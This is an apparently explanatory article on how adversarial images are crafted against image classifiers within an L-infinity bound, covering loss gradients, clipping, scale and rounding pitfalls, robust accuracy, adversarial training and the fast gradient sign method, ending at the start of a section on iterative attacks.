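# How adversarial images are made within an L-infinity bound, from FGSM to the Square attack

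## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the L-infinity bound

An adversarial example is an input altered, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers have studied the effect most closely in image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The alteration can be so slight that a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. The definition needs a limit because pasting a truck into the picture could also change the label to "truck". The most common limit caps how much any single pixel value may change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Square attack are very different, but both look for a picture that the model misclassifies within this limit.

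### From pixels to a loss

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Each value is normally a whole number from 0 to 255, because the file format allots 8 bits to it. Software divides the values by 255 and puts them in one list x of d numbers between 0 and 1. Each number is a coordinate, so a colour pixel contributes three. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, is 32×32 pixels, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, often enter a classifier at 224×224 pixels, which gives d = 150,528. The handwritten digits of MNIST are 28×28 grey pixels, so d = 784.

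The network turns x into one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax then converts the K logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Researchers usually treat p_i as the model's probability for class i. The label is the class with the largest p_i. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is "cat".

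Training needs a number for how wrong the model is on a picture whose true class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, which comes to 0.41 for the cat above. During training, software computes how L changes with each weight of the network and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can turn the same machinery around: hold the weights fixed, compute how L changes with each coordinate of the picture, and alter the picture to raise it. That list of d rates of change is the input gradient, ∇L, and one backward pass through the network yields all of it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out in terms of the logits:

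∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i (sum over the wrong classes i)

The first term lowers the logit of the true class, and the second raises the logits of the other classes, each in proportion to the probability that class already has. An attack on the cat picture therefore pushes harder towards "dog" than towards "truck". Suppose the altered picture has logits 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1. The probability of "cat" has dropped to 0.37, that of "dog" has risen to 0.50, and the loss is 0.99, so the classifier now labels the picture "dog".

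### Goals and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difficulty depends on the target. Turning a cat into a dog, for example, usually takes a smaller change than turning it into a truck. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore reported targeted results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Targeted success rates are comparable only if the targets were chosen by the same rule.

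Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute input gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker can only submit pictures and receive the score or probability of each class. In a decision-based attack, the attacker receives only the predicted label. Each run of the target model on one picture is a query, and queries are the main resource that attacks without gradients use. An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model while hardly querying the target, and these often fool the target too.

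A fixed cap on the perturbation does not suit decision-based methods well. Many of them start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original, checking the label at each step. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks without access to the weights, points out that the perturbation budget used for score-based attacks does not apply to this procedure. The natural result to report is the image's distance from the original when the procedure stops.

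Researchers disagree about whether white-box access is a realistic assumption. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) calls it clearly impractical against real systems. Carlini and Wagner call it conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can query a model can train a substitute and attack that. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because white-box and query attacks serve different purposes. A test of whether an adversarial image exists near a given photograph should use all the information available, while query attacks better show what an outsider could do to an online service.

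### The attack as a constrained problem

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered picture and the original, with one number per coordinate. The L-infinity norm of δ is its largest absolute entry:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ_1|, …, |δ_d|)

The budget ε is the most that any coordinate may change. An untargeted attack is then an attempt to solve

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i.

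The second condition keeps every pixel value between black and full intensity, so the result is a valid image. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the target class.

The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is a proxy for that. If the loss is below log 2 (0.69), the true class has more than half of the probability, so the label must be right. If the loss exceeds log K (2.30 for ten classes), the true class has less than an equal share, so another class must be ahead. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread, so an image with a higher loss can be classified correctly while one with a lower loss is not. This is one reason attackers have tried objectives other than cross-entropy.

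An older form of the problem minimises the size of the perturbation instead of fixing a limit on it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest δ that gives the picture a chosen label while keeping pixel values valid. Carlini and Wagner kept that form. It gives a distance for each picture, whereas a fixed budget shows only whether an attack succeeds within it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) favours the smallest-perturbation approach for evaluation and presents tests at a single ε as brittle. The fixed budget is still the common convention, and FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and the Square attack all work within one.

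### The box, its corners and clipping

The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε applies to each coordinate separately, so how far one coordinate moves does not affect how far the others may move. With two coordinates, the permitted set is a square centred on the original, and with three it is a cube. For an image with d coordinates, it is a d-dimensional box with sides of length 2ε. At each corner of the box, every coordinate has moved by exactly +ε or −ε. There are 2^d corners, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a 925-digit number, far too many to try them all.

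Corners matter because small changes add up across coordinates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the coordinates. Adding δ changes the score by w_1δ_1 + … + w_dδ_d. The largest change within the box comes from moving each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which leads to a corner. The change is then ε times d times the average size of a weight, so it grows with the number of coordinates even though each one still moves by only ε. If every weight has size 0.01, d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the best corner shifts the score by 0.96. A corner with random signs typically shifts it by about 0.017, some 55 times less, because most of the contributions cancel. This is why a classifier can be right on an image with random noise and wrong on the same image with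 a chosen pattern of the same strength. A deep network is not linear, so its worst point need not be a corner, but many attacks still end at or near one.

An attack that moves through the box in steps will sometimes leave it. Projection brings the picture back to the nearest permitted point, and for a box this is simple, since each coordinate can return on its own:

new value = min( max(value, x_i − ε, 0), x_i + ε, 1 )

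The operation, known as clipping, enforces the budget and the valid range together. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), for instance, states the iterative attack with a single clip function for both.

If a coordinate has the value 100 and the budget is 8/255, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108. On the 0 to 1 scale, the original value is 0.392 and the range is 0.361 to 0.424. If the loss rises with this coordinate, an attack with a step size of 6/255 moves it to 106. The next gradient has the same sign, so the second step moves it to 112, four levels above the limit. Clipping sets it to 108 and discards the excess. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step starts from 108 and moves the coordinate to 102.

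When a coordinate is near black or white, part of the box falls outside the valid range. With ε = 8, a coordinate of 252 can fall to 244 but rise only to 255, and a coordinate of 0 can only rise. Most of the background in MNIST images is pure black, so subtracting ε from those pixels has no effect once they are clipped to the valid range.

### What other norms permit

Two other measures of size are common in the literature. L0 counts how many pixels or coordinates have changed, regardless of how much. L2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Turning one grey pixel from black to white gives an L0 of 1 and L2 and L-infinity norms of 1.0. This change is within an L0 budget of one pixel but exceeds an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Changing every coordinate by one level gives an L-infinity norm of only 1/255 but the largest possible L0.

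An L2 budget lets the attacker change a few coordinates a lot or many coordinates a little. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers trained to resist attack. One of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 tracks has an L2 budget of 0.5 and another has an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Under the L2 budget, an attacker could change one coordinate by 127 levels, 254 coordinates by 8 levels each, or all 3,072 by 2.3 levels each. In practice, L2 attacks can concentrate their changes on the part of the image that most affects the model's output. L-infinity attacks tend to change the whole image, because leaving one coordinate unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to another.

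The two norms satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. Within the L-infinity bound ε, the L2 norm can reach ε√d at a corner, where every component of δ is ±ε, provided the corner lies within the valid range.

| Picture | d | ε | L2 length of a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 grey | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 3/255 | 4.56 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

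The longest permitted perturbation, measured in L2 norm, is therefore three and a half times as long for a 224×224 picture at ε = 4/255 as for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, even though ε is half as large. On CIFAR-10, this longest perturbation is also about three and a half times as long as the L2 budget of 0.5, which fits Bunzel's description of the L2 track as the weaker threat.

An L2 attack with a converted budget has more freedom than the original L-infinity attack, because an L2 ball that reaches the corners of the L-infinity box contains the whole box and also images outside it, including some in which a few pixels have changed from black to white. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, used the conversion to pair an L-infinity budget of 3/255 with an L2 budget of 5, rounded up from 4.56. Their two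 sets of results still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.97 across models, subjects and brain regions.

Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly captures human perception, and they decline to name a best one. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason for using L-infinity that does not depend on perception. An 8-bit file discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not change when every coordinate changes by less than that. Strictly, this justifies only budgets below 1/255, and the usual ones are larger.

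### Units, standardisation and rounding

Many comparisons between published results go wrong because ε is read on the wrong scale. A budget of 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale is the same as 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and authors use both. Bunzel writes 8/255 in the text and ε = 8 in the figure captions. A reader can work out which scale is meant, but a mismatch in code changes the bound. With ε = 8 on inputs between 0 and 1, the bound allows every possible image, so the attack may replace the original entirely. With ε = 8/255 on inputs between 0 and 255, each value may change by only three hundredths of one level, and the attack has almost no effect.

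Writing these values as decimals can introduce smaller errors. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, equates its default budget of 0.031 with 8/255, but 0.031 is 7.9 levels. It also equates its step size of 0.007 with 2/255, but 0.007 is 1.8 levels, about a tenth less than 2.

Standardisation is easier to get wrong. For many classifiers, the software first takes the pixel values between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean μ in each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the standardised values changes the picture by only 2/255. An attacker who applies the budget after standardisation without converting it runs the attack at a quarter of the intended strength, and the model looks more robust than it is. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026), a study of classifiers for price-chart images, gives the correction. The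 budget always refers to the raw picture, so an attack on standardised inputs uses a budget of ε/σ and a step size of α/σ in each channel, with a valid range from (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ. A simpler remedy is to treat standardisation as the model's first layer, so that the attack always works on values between 0 and 1.

Pixel scaling conventions vary even among copies of well-known networks. Bu and colleagues list three for ImageNet models: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus the mean, where i is the integer pixel value. If a budget of 8/255 isn't converted to the network's scale, it allows 8 levels of change under the first, 4 under the second and 0.03 under the third. Budgets in older papers also depend on the scale. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the ε = 0.007 in their paper's best-known picture corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's own conversion,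 although it would be 1.8 levels on the 0 to 1 scale. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 likewise refers to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

Rounding can also undo an attack. Attacks compute with real numbers, but image files store whole numbers, so saving an adversarial example shifts each coordinate by up to half a level. Bu and colleagues ran 20 published tools with their default settings, saved the results as valid images and classified them again. Fourteen of the tools lost some of their successes. On ImageNet pictures, the success rate of the implementation of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fell from 100% to 10%. The rate for DeepFool, which also seeks the smallest perturbation, fell from 100% to 23%. The datasets and models differed from tool to tool, so these figures can't be used to rank the attacks. They do show that methods that stop just past the point where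 the label flips are fragile, because they leave no margin for rounding. Carlini and Wagner had anticipated the problem. Their paper recommends rounding first and then, where the attack has failed, adjusting one pixel value at a time, which they say always repaired it.

Rounding affects L-infinity attacks less when the budget is a whole number of pixel levels, because the corners of the L-infinity box then lie on whole numbers and rounding cannot move an image outside it. On MNIST, the success rate of FGSM at ε = 0.3, or 76.5 levels, fell from 98.61% to 98.58% after the images were saved. The gap disappeared when Bu and colleagues set ε to 76/255. But the success rate of NES-PGD, a score-based L-infinity attack that estimates gradients from queries, fell from 100% to 53%.

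### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

The standard measure of a model's resistance to attack is its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly after each has been attacked. Images the model misclassified before the attack count as failures. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack flips 400 of those, the robust accuracy is 50%. The attack's success rate among the correctly classified images is 44%, so success rates need to be converted before they can be compared with robust accuracies.

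A measured robust accuracy applies only to a particular budget and attack. It is an upper bound on the true value for that budget. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no point in the box changes the label, and such proofs are much harder to obtain for large networks.

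The most durable way of raising the figure is adversarial training, in which developers make adversarial examples against the current weights at each stage of training and train the model to classify them correctly. They have to keep making new examples because a picture that fooled earlier weights may not fool the current ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half of the training loss to ordinary pictures and half to FGSM examples. On MNIST, at ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested the model with the same one-step attack they had used in training, a weakness that later work exposed. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel finds that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard classifies 93.6% of them correctly, against 99.5% for the best conventional model.

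### From 2013 to 2026

Spammers and researchers were defeating learned filters by 2004, but adversarial images for deep networks date from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They made the images with a slow general-purpose optimiser and found that many also fooled networks trained separately on other data. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a single gradient step under an L-infinity cap, which made adversarial training fast enough to be practical. By 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had divided that step into several smaller ones, and Carlini and Wagner had used stronger optimisation to break a prominent defence, defensive distillation, on 100% of the images they tried. Aleksander Madry and colleagues then made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack and the basis of adversarial training. New defences continued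 to fail, often because their inventors had tested them with weak or badly tuned attacks. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes Auto-PGD and the Square attack and needs no tuning. On more than 50 published models it lowered nearly every reported robust accuracy, in 13 cases by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench adopted it for its rankings. In Bunzel's survey of July 2026, the highest robust accuracies on that leaderboard are 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255, both by models from 2024, the latest year with any entries. The older attacks are still in regular use. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (September 2026) runs FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and Square at a software library's default bound of 8/255, and lists not varying that bound as one of its limitations.

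## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is still in regular use, needs only one input gradient. It changes every coordinate of the image by the full budget ε, up where the loss rises with that coordinate and down where it falls. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it in 2014 from the disputed claim that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions.

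### Why the sign appears

Close to the original picture, the loss is nearly a linear function of the perturbation:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g_1δ_1 + … + g_dδ_d

Here g_i is the i-th entry of the input gradient ∇L at the original picture. (Many papers write J for the loss.) The term L(x, y) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Each δ_i appears in one term, and the box limits each δ_i separately, so the problem splits into d problems with one coordinate each. If g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = +ε. If g_i is negative, it is δ_i = −ε. If g_i is zero, the coordinate has no effect and the formula leaves it alone. Together these choices give

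δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Every term now equals ε|g_i|, so the predicted rise in the loss is

ε(|g_1| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖∇L‖₁

where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. Under the linear approximation no other point in the box does better, because no single term can exceed ε|g_i|.

The formula uses only the sign of each slope, so a coordinate with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 10. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is instead proportional to the gradient.

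*SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, notes that software then clips the result to the valid pixel range. The real gain can therefore be smaller than ε‖∇L‖₁. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and its only setting is ε.

### A picture with four pixels

Take a linear classifier for pictures of four grey pixels. Its weights are (2, −1, 1, −3), and it labels a picture "cat" if the weighted sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2) has the score

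2 × 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.7

and is therefore a cat. To lower the score with ε = 0.15, the attacker moves each pixel against the sign of its weight. The perturbation is (−0.15, +0.15, −0.15, +0.15), and the picture becomes (0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.35). Its score is 0.9 − 0.55 + 0.35 − 1.05 = −0.35, so the label is now "dog". The drop of 1.05 is exactly ε times the L1 norm of the weights, 0.15 × 7. Any budget above 0.1 would have been enough.

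Suppose the attacker picks the four signs by tossing a coin. The average effect on the score is zero, and the standard deviation is 0.15 × √(4 + 1 + 1 + 9), or about 0.58. Only 3 of the 16 corners of the box change the label from cat to dog. The corner FGSM picks moves the score by 1.8 times that standard deviation. With d weights of equal size, this factor is √d, or 388 for a 224×224 colour picture.

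FGSM normally works on the loss rather than the raw score. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, the attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.41 and raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.88. The linear approximation predicts a rise of only 0.35 instead of 0.48, but the loss always rises when the score falls, so the corner with the lowest score still has the highest loss. FGSM can therefore find the best point even when the predicted gain is wrong, provided the signs are right. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is exact for logistic regression. Their logistic model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM digits at ε = 0.25.

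### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly. Szegedy and colleagues had guessed in 2013 that the cause was strong non-linearity, which left tiny, improbable pockets of adversarial examples scattered through the space of images. In a linear model, many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues extended this argument to deep networks, which consist largely of parts that designers keep close to linear because such parts are easy to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even S-shaped units operate mostly on the nearly straight middle of their curve. A perturbation computed as if the network were linear should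 therefore reduce the real network's accuracy.

FGSM was the test of that prediction, and these were the results:

| Data and ε | Model | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | softmax classifier (linear) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, 0.25 | maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | convolutional maxout network | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| MNIST, 0.25 | radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

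The budgets are large. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range and plainly visible, but the justification was that MNIST pixels mean roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed values. The radial basis function network is an exception, as the argument predicts. Its units respond only near a stored centre, so it gives almost no confidence to any class when the input is far from the training data. It makes many mistakes, but rarely with high confidence.

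As further evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit along the FGSM direction and recorded the ten logits. Each logit followed a piecewise linear path, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε, so the adversarial region did not appear to be a small pocket. Linearity could also explain why different models make the same mistake, if all of them resemble the linear classifier for the same data. When FGSM digits fooled both a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network. Averaging did not help much. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the digits that FGSM made against the whole ensemble. Training on random noise, which does not line up with any particular weight vector, also helped little. A network trained with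 a random +ε or −ε on every pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network.

These experiments establish that the loss keeps rising along one computed direction for a useful distance. The attack does not require the network to be linear everywhere nearby, and the experiments do not establish that it is. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step along the gradient is enough to flip the output of a two-layer network with random weights, and that the step is only about 1/√d as long as the picture. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extended the result to networks of any width, with many layers and a broad class of units. Their proof needs approximate linearity only along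 the gradient. Both results use the gradient instead of its sign and concern networks before training, so they show that vulnerability can come with the architecture but do not measure how much training adds.

### Objections and rival accounts

Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenged the argument most directly, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They observed that the effect of the perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score it has to overturn, so the ratio need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 by interpolation, which gave about fifty times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier on the 3s and 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. That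 is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not made the attack easier.

Which side is right depends on how well the weights match the images. Interpolation stretches the digits and the learned weights together, so the score and the effect of the perturbation both grow in proportion to d. If the weights are unrelated to the image, positive and negative contributions to the score mostly cancel. The score then grows only in proportion to √d, so adding pixels helps the attacker. The random networks of Montanari and Wu are an example of this second case. Trained networks on real photographs fall somewhere between the two, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

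In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) scaled the same photographs down to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks. They then used an iterative gradient attack to measure the smallest distortion that fools a network on 90% of the pictures. Attacks became easier as the resolution rose. For an EfficientNet that classified vegetable seeds, with JPEG compression at its input, the typical change per coordinate fell from about 1.4 levels out of 255 at the lowest resolution to 0.7 at the highest. This supports the view that dimension matters for real images, though not necessarily for the reason given in 2014. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

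Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The right half of the picture is black in one class and white in the other, and the left half is noise in both. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, so the only way to change its answer is to repaint the right half, which a person would notice too. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. They argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes tilts until it lies close to the data. The boundary can tilt without any loss of accuracy along directions in which the training pictures hardly vary. A stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) reduces the tilt.

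Another objection to the linear explanation is that iterative attacks, which repeat the gradient step, do much better than a single step, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. If the loss were linear throughout the box, one step would reach the best corner and repeating it would gain nothing. Adversarial training poses a similar difficulty, because if networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, making them robust should not make them more linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved, and hence more linear, around the data. They got about as much robustness by penalising curvature directly. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network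 decision boundaries*, measured class boundaries around CIFAR-10 test pictures and also found flatter ones after adversarial training.

The expression ε‖∇L‖₁ depends on how steep the loss is, so a linear function with small slopes is safe. This suggests that "too steep in too many coordinates" would fit the evidence better than "too linear". Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed in 2014 that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than isolated pockets, and this has held up well. Paiton and colleagues searched up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions around each picture and found that the decision boundary stayed close throughout a large subspace, with the distance to it growing slowly and smoothly.

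One of several recent rival explanations for the steepness is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. An ordinary picture activates few features at a time, so the interference between them stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and the interference then adds up across hidden features as small changes add up across pixels in the older argument.

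Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. On a ResNet18 they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only through an indirect measure, so the causal claim rests mainly on the toy models. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this with an earlier proposal by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers rely on "non-robust" features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that an imperceptible change can reverse. Adversarial training makes a network drop these features, and it then needs less superposition to represent the rest.

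Salvatore and colleagues look instead at the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, this set varies along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary along 10 to 20. A set that varies along nearly all dimensions passes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, which fits this account but does not show whether lower dimension causes robustness or the reverse. As of March 2026, they saw no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. These disputes do not affect the derivation of FGSM, which needs only a gradient whose signs stay informative over a distance of ε.

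### Other one-step attacks

A targeted version of FGSM lowers the loss for a chosen class t instead of raising it for the true class y:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed setting t to the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the picture. They chose it because many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are similar. An untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas the least likely class for a dog is something like an aeroplane. They introduced this target for an iterative attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, their second paper from the same year, also used it with a single step and tried a randomly chosen target. Another variant in that paper replaces the true label in ordinary FGSM with the label that the network predicts.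 This removes label leaking, in which a network trained on images made with the true label can infer that label from the perturbation.

Other one-step attacks keep the sizes of the slopes. The raw-gradient form divides the gradient by its L2 norm and moves by ε along it:

x′ = x + ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

The raw-gradient step's ε is an L2 length, so it is not comparable with the ε of FGSM. On a 224×224 colour picture with ε = 16 levels, the FGSM perturbation has an L2 length of up to 6,208 levels, while the raw-gradient step has a length of 16. A second form of the step divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that the steepest coordinate moves by ε and the rest by less. This perturbation stays within the L-infinity bound but lowers the score less than FGSM does. In the four-pixel example, it would be (−0.10, +0.05, −0.05, +0.15) and would lower the score to −0.05, just enough to change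 the label, whereas FGSM lowers the score to −0.35.

The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a widely used software library, uses the name FGSM for the L1, L2 and L-infinity versions of the attack, although only the L-infinity version uses the sign. It also has a mode that searches for the smallest ε that changes the label. A reported "FGSM" result may therefore refer to any of several attacks, so comparing results requires checking which norm was used.

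Goodfellow and colleagues also took a single gradient step from images of random noise towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. This succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. "Airplane" was the hardest, at 24.7%.

### Why a larger budget hardly helps on ImageNet

On ImageNet, FGSM is a weaker attack than the MNIST figures suggest. Kurakin and colleagues report an error rate of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels out of 255. The networks already misclassified more than a fifth of the unaltered pictures, so the attack itself accounts for only part of that. The more surprising feature is how little a sixteenfold increase in the budget achieves. The same paper gives these accuracies for Inception v3 networks with standard training:

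| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

The rows come from different training runs, so small differences between them mean little. Within each row, a bound of two levels is enough to do nearly all the damage, and the one-step targeted attack even becomes slightly less effective as the bound rises from 8 to 16.

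A larger box contains the smaller one, so the true worst case can only get worse as ε grows. FGSM, however, tests only one corner of the box, and the corner at ε = 16 is a different image from the corner at ε = 2. An image that fooled the network at ε = 2 is still permitted at ε = 16, but FGSM no longer tests it.

The new corner may be no better because the gradient describes the loss only near the original picture. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and it moves to another linear piece whenever a unit switches on or off. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proves that FGSM raises the loss of such a network if ε is small enough that no unit switches, but this guarantee does not hold for larger ε. Suppose the loss rises until a coordinate has increased by 3 levels, then falls. A step of 2 levels raises the loss, but a step of 16 overshoots the peak. With many thousands of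 coordinates, some overshoot while others still gain, and the loss barely changes overall. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) says that such an attack "underfits" the model.

At very small budgets, where the approximation is good, the error rises with ε. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that it follows a power of ε, with a similar form in many networks. At larger budgets, Kurakin and colleagues found that accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and then fell almost to zero at 128. By then the perturbation had made the pictures unrecognizable to people too, so the final drop doesn't show that the attack had improved. Iterative attacks, which recompute the gradient at each step, are much more effective within the same bound. At ε = 16, FGSM fooled one Inception v3 network on 65% of a sample of pictures, while an iterative attack aimed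 at the least likely class fooled it on all of them.

The crude pattern has the one advantage of holding up well when an image is printed and photographed. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs. Of the three kinds they tried, FGSM images were the most likely to remain adversarial. Images from the iterative attack on the least likely class, the strongest attack on the digital images, were the least likely to.

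### FGSM in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use FGSM mainly to train models, where its speed matters most. Each update in adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes ten gradients for the images and one for the weights, while training with FGSM takes only one of each. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives this saving as the motive for the field of fast adversarial training. It also notes that models trained on plain FGSM examples tend to fail against iterative attacks, sometimes after a sudden collapse during training called catastrophic overfitting.

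Much current work therefore tries to keep the single step and prevent the failure. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares such methods, lists variants that start the step from gradient information saved earlier in training or from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a model on many pictures. Free adversarial training instead saves computation by using the same backward pass to update both the picture and the weights. *SORA* includes plain FGSM training as a baseline because that method is known to collapse. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that researchers are beginning to extend these techniques from image classifiers to multimodal models, which combine several kinds of input.

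FGSM is also still the usual first example of an attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) begins its survey of methods with FGSM and repeats the linear explanation without mentioning the later objections. FGSM can expose a weak model with one backward pass, but it cannot show that a model is robust.

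## Repeated gradient steps: the basic iterative method, PGD and Auto-PGD

FGSM takes a single step of the maximum allowed size, using the gradient at the original image. An iterative attack stays within the same L-infinity bound but takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Twenty steps require 20 times as much computation as FGSM, but the attack can change direction when the loss stops rising.

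### Where a single step fails

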